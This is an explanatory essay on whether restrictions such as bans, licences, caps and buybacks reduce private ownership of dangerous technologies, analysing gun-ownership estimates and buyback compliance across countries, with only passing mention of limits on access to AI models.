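# Can restrictions keep a dangerous technology out of private hands? Evidence from weapons laws and from limits on access to AI models

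## What would it mean for a restriction to work?

Governments limit private access to many technologies that can do serious harm, including firearms, explosives, poisons and, more recently, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A restriction is any legal or technical limit on who may own or use such a technology, from a licence to a total ban. Supporters of restrictions tend to argue that a technology does less damage when fewer people have it. Opponents tend to answer that anyone who means harm will get it anyway, so the law burdens only harmless people. Guns are a good test of these claims because almost every country regulates them and the rules differ a great deal. An AI model differs from a gun in important ways (a copy costs almost nothing, for example), but the argument over access to it is much the same.

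Most of the world's guns belong to civilians. In *Completing the Count* (2007), the Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, said civilians owned about 650 million guns, roughly three-quarters of the known total. That figure is largely an estimate, because governments had shared records for only about 78 million of those guns.

### Kinds of restriction

In *Balancing Act*, Parker (2011) compared the gun laws of 28 countries and 14 states or territories, and sorted the rules by whether they govern the weapon, its owner or its use. A few kinds of rule recur in these laws.

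A ban forbids possession. Most of the countries in Parker's sample ban automatic firearms, which keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger. A licence lets a person own the item if they meet certain conditions. New South Wales, Australia, requires a background check, a "fit and proper person" test, a "genuine reason" such as hunting, a permit for each weapon and a 28-day wait for the first one, according to The Independent's *Bondi gunman had 'no incidents' with his firearms licence*. Registration puts items on an official record, but many can remain unregistered. When West Germany brought in comprehensive registration in 1972, the register held 3.2 million of an estimated 17 to 20 million guns.

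A cap limits how many items one person may hold. *Firearms Amendment Bill 2026*, a briefing for the parliament of neighbouring Victoria (Tonkin, 2026), reports that New South Wales now allows farmers and sport shooters ten guns and most other licence holders four. Controls on imports or inputs act earlier in the supply chain. Tonkin describes two recent Australian examples, a federal law that tightened import rules for certain guns and a Queensland law that made it an offence to possess blueprints for 3D-printed firearms. Supervised access lets people use an item without taking it away, as when a shooting range hires out a rifle for an hour, or when a company runs an AI model on its own computers and can refuse users.

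### Four different aims

A legislator who votes for a restriction may want fewer owners, fewer items, no access for the people most likely to do harm, or less harm. These are different aims, though people often talk about them as one. Australia shows how much a restriction's success can vary from one aim to another.

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australian governments responded by banning certain rifles and shotguns, tightening licences and running a buyback, which paid owners to hand in weapons. The number of licence holders fell from 6.52 per 100 people in 1997 to 3.41 in 2020, according to the University of Sydney's *Gun ownership figures revealed 25 years on from Port Arthur massacre* (2021). The Australia Institute's *Guns in Australia* (2025) gives about 3 million guns before the reforms, fewer than 2.5 million after them and more than 4 million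 in 2024. An official count published by the Department of Home Affairs in *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* (2026) found 4,113,735 guns and 929,741 licences, or about 4.4 guns per licence. The population grew by 40 per cent between the reforms and 2021, however, and registered guns per head hardly changed. The reforms were therefore followed by a large fall in the number of owners but only a temporary fall in the number of guns, so whether they worked depends on which of these was the aim.

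Neither count measures whether the guns are in dangerous hands. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. One of the two men accused, Sajid Akram, legally owned six rifles and shotguns, the Associated Press reported. He had waited three years for his licence instead of the usual six to ten weeks, but the state premier attributed the delay to bureaucratic muddle, not to any threat he posed. Of the reforms that followed, the cap would have limited a recreational hunter like Akram to four guns. The new citizenship rule would have refused him a licence altogether, since he was an Indian citizen. Unlike the cap, which limits how many guns a person can own, the citizenship rule excludes a whole class of owners, most of whom are harmless.

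Reducing the number of dangerous items does not necessarily reduce harm by much, either. In *Interventions Aimed at Illegal Firearm Acquisition*, a National Academies committee estimated the effect of a typical city gun buyback. Americans owned about 70 million handguns in 1999, and about 6,500 US homicides that year involved one. Even if each homicide involved a different handgun, the chance of a given handgun being used in one that year was about 1 in 10,000. A typical buyback collects fewer than 1,000 guns, so it should prevent less than 0.1 homicides a year. The committee thought even that estimate was too high, because people tend to turn in guns that are broken or that they inherited and never wanted.

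### Stock and flow

The Australian rebound is easier to follow with two terms. The stock is the items already in private hands when a restriction begins. The flow is the new items that enter private hands each year, by sale, import, theft or home manufacture. From one year to the next:

next year's stock = this year's stock − wear and surrender + new inflow

In symbols, S(t+1) = S(t) − w·S(t) − B(t) + F(t), where w is the share of items that wear out in a year, B is the number that owners surrender and F is the inflow. (A burglary moves a gun from one private owner to another and leaves the total alone. It counts as inflow if S covers only the guns that criminals hold, and the same equation works for that smaller stock.)

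If a country with a million guns stopped all inflow and 1 per cent of the remaining guns wore out each year, it would have 990,000 guns after one year and 1,000,000 × 0.99ⁿ after n years. The stock would halve in about 69 years. A buyback that collected 40 per cent of the guns would leave 600,000 at once, a reduction that would take about 51 years through wear alone.

The 1 per cent annual loss rate is an assumption the Small Arms Survey used for illustration, based on a typical gun lasting 100 years. Nobody has measured the real rate, and it may be much lower. The Trace (2021), an American news site that covers guns, found no US figure it trusted and guessed that fewer than 500,000 guns leave circulation each year. That is under 0.13 per cent of the 393 million guns it took as the total. At that rate, a stock with no new guns added would take more than five centuries to halve.

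Inflow is rarely zero. The table adds 20,000 new guns a year to the same country, keeping wear at 1 per cent.

| | At the start | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new guns, no buyback | 1,000,000 | 904,000 | 778,000 | 605,000 |
| No new guns, 40% buyback | 600,000 | 543,000 | 467,000 | 363,000 |
| 20,000 new guns a year, no buyback | 1,000,000 | 1,096,000 | 1,222,000 | 1,395,000 |
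| 20,000 new guns a year, 40% buyback | 600,000 | 734,000 | 911,000 | 1,153,000 |

With steady inflow, the stock moves towards the level at which wear cancels new arrivals, which is F divided by w, here 2 million. The buyback delays this by some years, but only a lower inflow changes the level itself.

An annual inflow of 2 per cent of the stock is plausible. The Small Arms Survey (2002) put world production at about 1 per cent of the stock a year. According to University of Sydney figures, Australians import between 65,000 and 116,000 guns a year, which is 2.6 to 4.6 per cent of the 2.5 million that remained after the buyback. With those imports and 1 per cent wear, the equation gives between 3.5 and 4.7 million guns in Australia by 2024. The actual number was a little over 4 million. Legal imports are therefore enough to explain the rebound without any smuggling, although the fit does not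 establish the true rate of wear.

New South Wales first limited the flow of guns to buyers and is now trying to reduce the stock that people already own. Its cap already applies to anyone who wants to buy another gun, but in November 2026 the authorities had not yet applied it to people who own more than it allows, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*. Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings* reported that the buyback, which opened that month, could bring in up to 274,000 guns and that 18 per cent of licence holders are eligible. That would be nearly a quarter of the state's registered guns, or about as many as would wear out in 27 years at 1 per cent a year, and no owner would have to lose their licence.

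Caps can do this because gun ownership is concentrated. Azrael, Hepburn and colleagues (2017) found in *The Stock and Flow of U.S. Firearms* that the 8 per cent of US gun owners with ten or more guns held 39 per cent of privately owned guns in 2015.

### Casual and determined users

Casual users give up when access becomes difficult or illegal, but determined users look for another route. Suppose a million people would buy a weapon if shops sold it freely, and 1,000 of them would use it to hurt someone. A law that stops 900,000 of the buyers, including only 200 of those 1,000, cuts ownership by 90 per cent but harm by only 20 per cent.

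Cook and Pollack (2017), in *The Underground Gun Market*, argue that for crime the flow of guns to offenders matters more than the 270 million or so guns that Americans already own. Offenders have usually not had their guns for long. In a thought experiment, Cook and Pollack suppose that police could block every transaction that arms teenagers, gang members and others whom the law bars from owning guns. They expect that gun violence would then fall to a fraction of its level within six months, with nearly all the existing guns still in place. The law already forbids most of these transactions. By the figures they cite, about two in three people arrested for gun violence or other gun offences were too young to own a gun or had a criminal record or some other visible trait that disqualified them.

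The practical question is how hard it is for a determined user to get round the law. The difficulties include the price, the hours spent finding a seller, the risk of arrest and the chance that the seller turns violent. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2007), in *Underground Gun Markets*, talked to gang members, thieves, dealers and police in Chicago and found these difficulties considerable, because the market was illegal and had few buyers and sellers. Gangs could get round them, but Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2005) noted in an earlier version of the paper that gang leaders mostly supplied their own members, usually through loans or rentals with conditions.

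New York looks similar nearly twenty years later. Wade, Loeffler and Brunson (2026), in *Thin markets and thick networks*, interviewed 92 people involved in the illegal gun trade in Brooklyn and the Bronx. Buyers with trusted contacts and a reputation for discretion got guns sooner and at lower prices. Others with the same money and motive might face inflated prices, long delays or refusal. The interviews cannot show how many people the law deterred entirely, because someone who gave up early would not have been in the trade to interview.

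A person's determination can also change over time. The National Academies committee pointed out that someone may value a gun far more in the hours after an insult than once the anger has passed. A law that only slows people down can therefore prevent some harm.

Official counts of people stopped tend to make a law look more effective than it is. American background checks blocked some 840,000 of nearly 38 million applications between March 1994 and the end of 2001. But the committee noted that a convicted felon who applies at a shop counter may well be less dangerous than the average felon, because he tried the lawful route. Determined users also turn to other items or sources that serve about as well. In 1993 Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month. Among guns that police in the Northeast traced, Virginia dealers had sold 35 per cent of those bought before the law and 16 per cent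 of those bought after it. The drop could mean that fewer guns reached the Northeast, or that traffickers bought them in other states instead.

### Compared with what?

A ban's effect is the difference between what people own now and what they would have owned without the ban. Researchers call the second quantity the counterfactual, and it cannot be observed. Possession almost never falls to zero after a ban, so finding people who still own the banned thing does not show that the ban had no effect.

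The year before a law is often a poor guide to what would have happened without it. Cook and Pollack report that the share of American adults who own a gun fell from 28 per cent in 1980 to 22 per cent in 2014, without anything like Australia's reforms. They point to smaller households with fewer men and to the decline of hunting. Some of the fall in Australian licence holders may have similar causes, though that fall was much steeper.

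Trends can hide a success as easily as they can fake one. In the last row of the table the stock climbs back to a million after about 34 years, and a newspaper could fairly report that the country has as many guns as before the buyback. Without the buyback it would have had 1.29 million. (This assumes that owners did not spend the money on replacements. If they did, the gap closes sooner.)

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without a law by looking at a similar place that didn't pass one, and the result can depend heavily on which place they choose. Washington, DC's Firearms Control Regulations Act of 1975, which took effect in 1976, barred residents from acquiring handguns but let people keep those they had already registered. The National Academies committee reviewed two studies of the law's effect. Loftin and colleagues (1991) compared the city with its suburbs and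 found that gun homicides fell by 25 per cent in the city, with no consistent change outside it. Britt and colleagues (1996) instead compared it with Baltimore, where gun homicides had fallen in the same way without a new law, and found that the effect disappeared when they added two more years of data. The committee drew no conclusion about the ban. Baltimore seems a better comparison than the suburbs because it is also a large city, but it is only one city.

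## Do countries with stricter gun laws have fewer guns in private hands?

Some countries with stricter gun laws do have fewer guns in private hands. Japan has very strict laws and about one civilian gun for every 330 people, while the United States has comparatively weak laws and more guns than people. Between these extremes the pattern is much less clear. Austria and Canada regulate guns fairly strictly and have 30 or more for every 100 people, while Peru has looser laws and about two. Gun counts are also mostly estimates, and for many countries the error could easily be larger than any plausible effect of a law.

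### How researchers count guns

Almost everyone who compares gun ownership across countries uses figures from the Small Arms Survey. Before its work, estimates of the global total were little more than guesses, including the 500 million that two researchers separately proposed in 1995. The Small Arms Survey's *Estimating Civilian Owned Firearms* (2011) describes five kinds of evidence about ownership, all with serious faults.

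Registration records are the most reliable source on gun numbers where registration is compulsory and people comply. But they miss guns that people bought before the register existed, kept after a war, smuggled in or made at home. Expert estimates cover more countries but can differ widely. Published figures for Switzerland ranged from 1.2 million to 12 million guns, and the Small Arms Survey noted that higher figures tend to come from gun owners and police, and lower ones from advocates of gun control.

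Asking people directly in household surveys avoids some of this. But many surveys count households with guns rather than the guns themselves, and the person who answers may not know what a relative keeps. People may also lie. Where registration is compulsory, owners of unregistered guns have a reason to deny having them, so surveys probably miss the most guns in strict countries, which would make strict laws look more effective than they are.

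Researchers also use indirect signs, such as national income or the share of suicides that involve a gun. As a last resort, they assume a country has the same ownership rate as a similar country that they know more about.

For its 2007 estimates, the Small Arms Survey had both registration data and independent estimates for 52 countries, only independent estimates for another 25, and only registration data for 25 more. It predicted the number of guns in the remaining 76 countries mostly from national income. Those 76 countries accounted for about 76 million guns in the world total, more than half of them in China.

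Some of the later figures show similar shortcuts. In the Small Arms Survey's *Civilian Firearms Holdings, 2017*, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Oman all have exactly 16.7 guns per 100 people, because each estimate is based on comparison with other countries. For South Korea, Indonesia and Taiwan, the figure for unregistered guns is almost the same as the figure for registered ones, which suggests that someone estimated the total by doubling the number of registered guns.

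### The estimates for 2006 and 2017

The 2006 estimate of 650 million civilian guns was the midpoint of a range from 570 to 730 million. The Small Arms Survey's *Global Firearms Holdings* puts the 2017 figure at 857 million, about a third more. Better data explain some of the rise, but much of it is probably real. About 60 per cent of the rise comes from the United States, where the estimate went from 270 million to 393 million. Americans were acquiring around 14 million guns a year by then, according to the Small Arms Survey's *More than one billion firearms in the world*.

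Even the American figure is disputed. The Trace cites the National Firearms Survey, a Harvard and Northeastern project, which put the total at 265 million guns in 2015. That is 128 million fewer than the other count, a difference larger than the 2017 estimates for India and China combined.

| | Guns per 100 people, 2006 (range) | Guns per 100 people, 2017 | Registered, 2017 | Unregistered, 2017 |
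|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83–97 | 120.5 | 1.1 million | 392.3 million |
| Yemen | 32–90 | 52.8 | no figure | no figure |
| Canada | 25–38 | 34.7 | 2.1 million | 10.6 million |
| Switzerland | 31–61 | 27.6 | 0.8 million | 1.5 million |
| Germany | 24–36 | 19.6 | 5.8 million | 10.0 million |
| Australia | 15–16 | 14.5 | 3.2 million | 0.4 million |
| Brazil | 8.8 | 8.3 | 8.1 million | 9.4 million |
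| England and Wales | 3–8 | 4.6 | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| China | 2–4 | 3.6 | 0.7 million | 49.1 million |
| Japan | no figure | 0.3 | 0.18 million | 0.20 million |

The two columns of rates are not reliable evidence of a trend. The German estimate fell from 25 million guns to under 16 million in eleven years, but Germans are very unlikely to have got rid of nine million guns in that time. The earlier estimate was based on a guess for 1972 plus later legal purchases, while the later one drew on household surveys. South Korea's estimate fell from 510,000 to 79,000. A difference of a few guns per 100 people, between two countries or two years, therefore means very little, but the difference between Germany and Japan is far too large for counting errors to explain.

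The Small Arms Survey's 2017 estimate of guns in private hands is still the most recent global one. Some of its researchers have moved away from national totals. *Monitoring Civilian Firearms in Borderlands* (Carlson and Wairagu, 2026) describes a county in northern Kenya where officials estimate the number of guns as 10 per cent of the number of households, so the estimate rises only when the census counts more households. This method also places most of the guns in towns, although demand is probably greatest along grazing routes and borders. The paper proposes that officials divide each county into zones and track whether people in each zone are acquiring, keeping or losing guns. This could help Kenyan security officers a lot, but it can't be used to rank countries.

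### Guns that are not on the register

A strict law could reduce the number of registered guns without reducing the total if owners don't register their guns. In 2007, the Small Arms Survey tried to estimate how many guns are missing from registers. Across the 52 countries with data on both registered and total guns, the number of registered guns explained about half of the variation in the total (R² = 0.512, where 1 is a perfect fit). Unregistered holdings were on average 2.6 times as large as registered ones, and the survey used that ratio to estimate unregistered guns in most of the countries that had only registration data. The ratio is rough, since the survey's own totals for those countries, 4.2 million registered and 9.1 million unregistered guns, give about 2.2.

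Israel and Japan were exceptions. The Small Arms Survey earlier estimated that unregistered guns there numbered only a quarter to a half of registered ones, and described both countries as geographically or politically isolated. By 2017 it estimated a much higher proportion, with about 202,000 unregistered guns against 175,000 registered in Japan, and 267,000 against 290,000 in Israel. A change of method seems a more likely reason than a sudden increase in smuggling. The difference matters little for Japan, which would still have fewer than two guns per 100 people if the true number of unregistered guns were ten times the estimate.

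Unregistered guns can be legal. Nearly all American guns are unregistered because the United States has no general national register. In other countries the law requires registration but hardly anyone complies. The Democratic Republic of Congo had 216 registered guns in 2017 and an estimated 946,000 unregistered ones. Finnish officials once put unregistered guns at about 50,000, against 2.1 million registered. The Small Arms Survey found the unregistered figure suspiciously low and estimated five times as many in 2017. Even so, about six in seven Finnish guns were registered. Finland still had 32 guns per 100 people, so a well-run register does not imply that a country has few guns.

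### What national income predicts

The model that the Small Arms Survey used for countries without data gives a rough idea of how many guns a country would have if ownership depended only on income. It assumes that people buy more guns as they get richer, as they do with ordinary consumer goods, and leaves out law, fear and culture. Income per head explained about 29 per cent of the variation in ownership between countries (R² = 0.287). A typical prediction missed by about 13 guns per 100 people, which is nearly Australia's rate of ownership.

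The chapter works through six examples, and all of them closely follow one rule:

guns per 100 people ≈ 2.8 × income per head in thousands of US dollars

For Brazil, with an income of $2,900 a head, the rule gives about 8 guns per 100 people. The published prediction was 14.5 million guns, close to the independent estimate of 15.3 million. For the United States, at $37,800 a head, the model predicted 317 million, somewhat more than the 250 to 290 million that other evidence suggested. For England and Wales, at $29,900, it predicted 50.6 million, but the highest estimate from other evidence was 5.7 million. For Germany and Japan, it also predicted far more guns than there were.

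The Small Arms Survey attributed these shortfalls to law and culture. It noted that the United States, one of the few rich countries to fit the model, lacks strong gun laws and national registration. This guess is reasonable, but the model can't test it because it includes no measure of law or culture. Anything else that other rich countries share and the United States lacks would explain the shortfalls equally well.

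The straight line is also a problem because it implies that people who are ten times richer will own ten times as many guns, which is hard to believe of any durable good. The researchers saw that the relationship flattened at incomes above about $20,000 and suggested that a logarithmic scale might reduce the distortion. A flatter curve would remove much of the shortfall of 45 million guns in England and Wales, and the United States would be the outlier.

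Income explained even less of the variation in gun ownership in some other places. Among countries with incomes below $1,000 a head it explained only 8 per cent, and several poor countries that had been through wars had more guns than the model predicted. In East Asia it explained almost nothing.

### China's uncertain total

China's official register is a poor guide to how many guns civilians hold. A 1996 law bans civilians from owning guns without specific approval from the authorities, and a 2005 report counted only 680,000 legally registered guns among 1.3 billion people, which would have been among the lowest rates of gun ownership in the world. But according to the same report, the state gave civilians more than five million military guns in the 1950s and 1960s and never recovered them.

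Police seizures in China suggest an even larger number, though it is hard to say how large. Campaigns that began in 1996 had reportedly collected 2.3 million guns by 2002 and five million by 2005. A senior security official later said that police had seized 38 million between 1996 and 2006. The Small Arms Survey found such figures hard to believe and could not confirm them, but took them as a sign that guns were much more common than the register implied. Even accurate seizure figures would be a poor guide to the number of guns because, as Carlson and Wairagu point out, seizures depend more on how active the police are than on how many guns there are.

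The 2017 estimate for China is 49.7 million guns, 73 times the registered number. If it is right, Chinese civilians have 3.6 guns per 100 people, which is still fewer than in England and Wales. So China may well have both strict laws and low gun ownership, though not the near-total absence of guns that the register seems to show.

The Small Arms Survey also called China and India the clearest evidence that rising wealth can outweigh gun laws where culture does little to discourage ownership. For China this argument is close to circular, since the 2007 total of 40 million guns came from a model that assumes wealth drives ownership. The Indian total came from scaling up estimates for major cities, and neither figure is strong evidence on whether wealth or law matters more.

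### Japan as the strongest case

Japan is better evidence that strict laws and low gun possession go together, because almost any error in the count would leave the conclusion unchanged. *Firearm injury*, a comparison of 16 countries, describes a long and tedious process for buying a gun in Japan and China, with bans or tight limits on most major types. A Japanese buyer must also justify the purchase. In the United States and Yemen, a buyer can get most kinds of gun almost immediately. Those two countries had the highest ownership rates in the 2017 estimates, and Japan had one of the lowest.

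The same comparison gives reason for caution, because Germany and Austria also require a buyer to justify the purchase, yet they had about 20 and 30 guns per 100 people. Regional factors may also matter. Japan's neighbours South Korea and Taiwan had 0.2 and fewer than 0.1 guns per 100 people, although these are the estimates that appear to be simply double the number of registered guns.

Japan is a rich country of 126 million people with almost no guns in private hands. The Small Arms Survey grouped it with Poland as countries where strong legal barriers coincide with a dislike of guns. If few Japanese people would want a gun anyway, the law may be stopping far fewer people than the gap in gun ownership between Japan and the United States suggests.

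### Comparing the laws themselves

A better test would score the strictness of many countries' laws and check whether the strict ones have fewer guns. Little research does this. Parker compares the laws of 42 jurisdictions but doesn't judge whether they work, and Small Arms Survey (2011) notes in its summary that few such comparisons exist because national rules vary so much.

*Transnational study on the link between the possession of a firearm*, an undated paper by Dantinne and André on the website of an Australian shooters' association, lists scores for the strictness of gun laws in 52 countries, not including the United States. The scores run from 0 to 10 and come from a 2014 index of gun rights, which Dantinne and André reversed so that a high score means strict law. They used the scores to study homicide, but the scores can also be compared with the 2017 ownership estimates for the same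 countries. The correlation is about −0.07, where −1 would mean that ownership fell in a perfect straight line as strictness rose and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The seven countries with scores of 8 or more average about 10 guns per 100 people, and the five with scores below 5 average about 13.

| | Strictness score, 2014 | Guns per 100 people, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 9.25 | 16.7 |
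| Japan | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| New Zealand | 8 | 26.3 |
| Austria | 7.5 | 30.0 |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Serbia | 6.3 | 39.1 |
| Slovakia | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 27.6 |
| Peru | 4 | 2.0 |

This is weak evidence that gun laws make no difference, because both the index and the ownership figures are poor. Dantinne and André say that the index is not scientifically valid. Part of it covers rules on matters such as carrying a gun in public, which may have little effect on how many people own one. Kuwait has the highest score, but its ownership figure is one of the five identical Gulf estimates. Leaving out the United States also removes the country that would best fit the theory that weak laws lead to more guns.

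Western Europe, where the counts are better, gives somewhat more support to the theory that countries with stricter laws have fewer guns. LMU's *Restrictions rein in gun violence* (2019) describes an index by political scientists at the Munich university that rates British law as especially strict and Finnish and Swiss laws as the most liberal. The United Kingdom had about 5 guns per 100 people in 2017, Finland 32 and Switzerland 28. But Austria and Norway, which the index rates as stricter than Finland, had about as many guns per person as Finland and Switzerland.

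One reason strictness predicts ownership so poorly may be that a law can be strict about who gets a gun but let those who qualify own many. According to the Small Arms Survey, German law in the mid-2000s let a sport shooter keep four handguns and three semi-automatic long guns, with no fixed limit on single-shot weapons. Hunters could keep only two handguns but as many rifles and shotguns as seemed reasonable. A country with such rules and many hunters can legally have a lot of guns. Australia is now trying to address the same problem by capping the number of guns each owner can have.

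### Does low demand produce strict law?

A government can easily ban something that few voters own. Countries where people have little interest in guns may therefore have both low ownership and strict laws, even if the laws have no effect on ownership. This may be partly true of England and Wales, where the Small Arms Survey attributes low ownership to a strong anti-gun culture as well as to legal barriers. The culture presumably helped to create the barriers.

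Widespread gun ownership can also lead to strict laws. After the First World War, guns were cheap, many more people knew how to use them, and factories with spare capacity turned to civilian buyers. European governments and their colonies responded to the rise in ownership by setting up many of the first gun registers. Later, as automatic rifles and semi-automatic pistols became easier to get, Australia, Canada, Jamaica and the United Kingdom came under pressure to tighten their laws, often after a major crime.

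If countries pass strict gun laws because few people there want guns, a comparison between countries makes the laws look more effective than they are, but if they pass them in response to a surge in guns, it makes the laws look less effective. A correlation near zero could therefore be roughly right, or it could mask a real effect.

Demand for guns can fall without a change in the law. Europe had about ten million licensed hunters in the 1980s and six million in 2003, and the number in Italy fell from 2.3 million in the mid-1970s to just over 700,000. People had moved to cities and no longer needed to hunt for food.

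War also strongly affects gun ownership. Serbia, Slovenia and Slovakia have almost the same strictness score, but in 2017 Serbia had 39 guns per 100 people, Slovenia 16 and Slovakia 6.5. The most obvious reason is the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, in which Serbia was deeply involved, Slovenia fought for ten days and Slovakia took no part. War can also obscure the relationship between income and gun ownership across a region. In the 2007 data for sub-Saharan Africa, income explained 36 per cent of the variation in ownership, but 84 per cent without Angola, which had recently emerged from a long civil war.

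Being an island seems to affect gun ownership less than one might expect. A sea border should make smuggling harder, and Japan, an island country, has few guns. But Iceland, Malta and Cyprus had between 28 and 34 guns per 100 people, while Poland, Romania and the Netherlands had about 2.5 despite their long land borders. Ireland banned handguns in the early 1970s, and by the mid-2000s its police were worried about pistols and sub-machine guns smuggled in from the rest of Europe. They estimated that criminal gangs held about 5,000 guns, a tiny share of the country's total of at least 360,000. A sea border probably helps a country enforce a strict law, but it doesn't make people want fewer guns.

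The role of policing is harder to measure, because the countries with the weakest police also tend to have the worst data. In the Kenyan borderlands that Carlson and Wairagu studied, herders keep guns to protect livestock where the state offers little protection. Many of these guns are illegal, but local people see them as legitimate. Where people rely on guns this way, a stricter law would probably do little unless the state also provided the protection they need.

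### When one country changes its rules

Following one country over time avoids some of these problems, because its borders stay fixed and its culture usually changes slowly. A stricter law can still increase gun ownership, at least for a few months. Barak Ventura, Macinko and colleagues (2024), in *Association of State Firearm Laws With Firearm Ownership and Mortality*, studied 318 changes to American state gun laws between 2000 and 2019, 222 of them restrictive. They measured how much knowing about changes in the law improved a forecast of gun ownership. Nationally, ownership rose in the month that laws became stricter, and they found the same association one and three months later. They attributed this to panic buying, in which people rush to get a gun before the rules change.

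That explanation is plausible, but the ownership estimates are odd. They ranged from 54.7 million to 209 million American gun owners over the period, and it seems unlikely that so many people became owners and then stopped. The estimates rely partly on background checks, which rise whenever people rush to buy guns, so they probably track purchases more closely than ownership. Existing owners who buy another gun would add to the count. Also, within the Midwest, stricter gun laws were associated with lower ownership.

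Gun ownership can also grow for years under a strict system whose basic rules don't change. In *Good Guys With Guns?*, Mikola and Webb (2026) found in Canadian administrative data that handgun ownership rose by 50 per cent between 2013 and 2019. The number of restricted licences, which Canadians need to own a handgun, rose by 70 per cent. When a licensing system has no cap, the number of owners depends largely on how many people are willing to go through it. The handgun freeze that Canada later proposed would stop more handguns from entering private hands even when buyers qualify.

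The law can greatly affect which kinds of guns people own. In the Czech Republic, handguns rose from 3 per cent of registered guns in 1991 to 37 per cent in 2000. The Small Arms Survey attributes this partly to reforms that made handguns easier to own legally. Some of those handguns may already have been in the country, but the shift is large and in the direction one would expect if the law affects what people buy.

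In Russia, the estimated number of guns in civilian hands rose from no more than 500,000 in 1989 to between 6 and 14 million by the mid-2000s. Rising incomes can't explain the increase, because incomes were falling for much of that time. Legal barriers weakened, but the state also lost control of military stockpiles and people felt less safe, so there is no way to tell how much of the increase came from the weaker legal barriers.

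President Jair Bolsonaro's government loosened Brazil's gun laws from 2019, mostly by decree, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government tightened them again from 2023. These two changes should make Brazil a cleaner test, but there is no later estimate on the same basis to compare with the 17.5 million guns estimated in 2017. Counts of licences and registrations fill only part of the gap. About 9.4 million of those guns were unregistered, so a rise in registrations after the rules are loosened may partly reflect owners declaring old guns because it has become easier. A fall after the rules are tightened could mean that owners gave up their guns or that they stopped reporting them.

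## What happens when a government bans weapons that people already own?

Some owners hand their weapons in, others keep them, and governments rarely know how large either group is. A ban on new sales needs the cooperation of importers and shops, but a ban on weapons people already own depends on the owners, and the police often don't know who they are. Britain recovered about four in five of the handguns it banned in 1997. By June 2026, individual Canadians had declared about two in five of the guns their government had banned since 2020. New Zealand's 2019 programme may have collected between a quarter and nearly all of the banned guns.

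The usual measure of success is the compliance rate:

compliance rate = items surrendered, declared or registered ÷ estimated number the law covers

Officials can count the guns handed in, but the estimate of how many were owned is often little better than a guess. If that estimate is half the true total, the share handed in appears twice as high as it is. The true total must be at least the number handed in.

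| | What the law covered | Owners on a register? | Payment | Handed in or declared | Estimated number covered | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | Semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, pump-action shotguns | In some states | Market value | 642,000 | 0.8–1.6 million | 40–80% |
| Britain, 1997 | Nearly all handguns | Yes | Flat rate or market value | About 162,000 | About 200,000 | About 80% |
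| New Zealand, 2019 | Most semi-automatic guns | Mostly not | 25–95% of a list price | 57,716 | 50,000–240,000 | 24–100% |
| Canada, 2020–26 (individuals only) | Over 2,500 "assault-style" models | For many models | $150 to $10,000 or more | 68,793 declared | 166,555 | 41% |
| Serbia, 2023 | Guns already held illegally | No | None | Over 100,000 items, including explosives | Perhaps 1.4 million | Under 10% |

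Serbia's programme was an amnesty, a period in which people could hand in illegal weapons without prosecution. The other four followed new bans on guns that people had owned legally.

### Australia and its later amnesties

Australia's 1996 ban covered pump-action shotguns and semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, which reload themselves after each shot. Owners surrendered 642,000 long guns (rifles and shotguns) in the buyback, according to an official answer in the Australian Parliament. New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania had not required owners to register many kinds of long gun before the reforms, and the government had no reliable figure for how many of the banned guns people owned. The usual estimate, from *Australia* (Reuter and Mouzos, 2003), is that the buyback collected between 40 and 80 per cent of them, which implies that Australians had owned between 800,000 and 1.6 million.

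Surrender counts are a poor measure of compliance without an estimate of how many banned guns people owned. Tasmania collected 34,564 banned guns (Blake, 2005, *Gun Control in Tasmania*), or about seven for every 100 residents. New South Wales collected 155,774, or between two and three for every 100. Tasmanians may have been more willing to obey, or they may have owned more of the banned guns to begin with. New South Wales also took in 36,489 legal guns that their owners no longer wanted (Johns, 2004, *Gun Buyback and Amnesty in 1996-1997*). Including those would overstate the state's compliance by almost a quarter.

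*Don't Count on American Compliance With Gun Confiscation* (Swearer, 2020), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is almost certainly wrong to say that Australia collected only about 20 per cent of the banned guns. That would mean Australians had owned 3.2 million banned guns, when they had only about 3 million guns of every kind. The New American, a magazine that opposes gun control, gives 3.2 million as the total number of guns before the buyback, so the 20 per cent is probably the share of all guns, including the many that stayed legal.

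Many banned guns stayed in private hands, though. The encyclopedia article *National Firearms Agreement* cites a conservative 2013 estimate by the Australian Crime Commission that there were 250,000 long guns and 10,000 handguns on the illicit market. If all those long guns were banned guns that their owners had kept since 1996, the buyback collected 642,000 of 892,000 banned guns, or 72 per cent. Thieves and smugglers surely supplied some of them, which would make the true rate higher, but a conservative estimate may have missed many guns, which would make it lower.

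Australia held a national amnesty for illicit guns in 2017 and received about 57,000 guns. The Australian Border Force said the main target was the grey market, meaning guns that otherwise law-abiding people had never registered or surrendered. Officials did not expect criminals to hand in many. Even if every gun received had been illicit, the amnesty would have collected at most 22 per cent of the 260,000 or more illicit guns that police intelligence estimated were in the country.

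### Britain, New Zealand and Serbia

Britain banned nearly all handguns in 1997, after a man killed 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, Scotland. Owners already needed a police certificate that listed each handgun, so the police knew whom to contact and which handguns each owner had. The government put the number of legally held handguns at about 200,000, and owners surrendered about 162,000, or roughly 80 per cent. Owners could also export a handgun or have it deactivated, so the rest were not all kept illegally. The 80 per cent rate covers only legally held handguns, and the police had no comparable list of those that criminals held.

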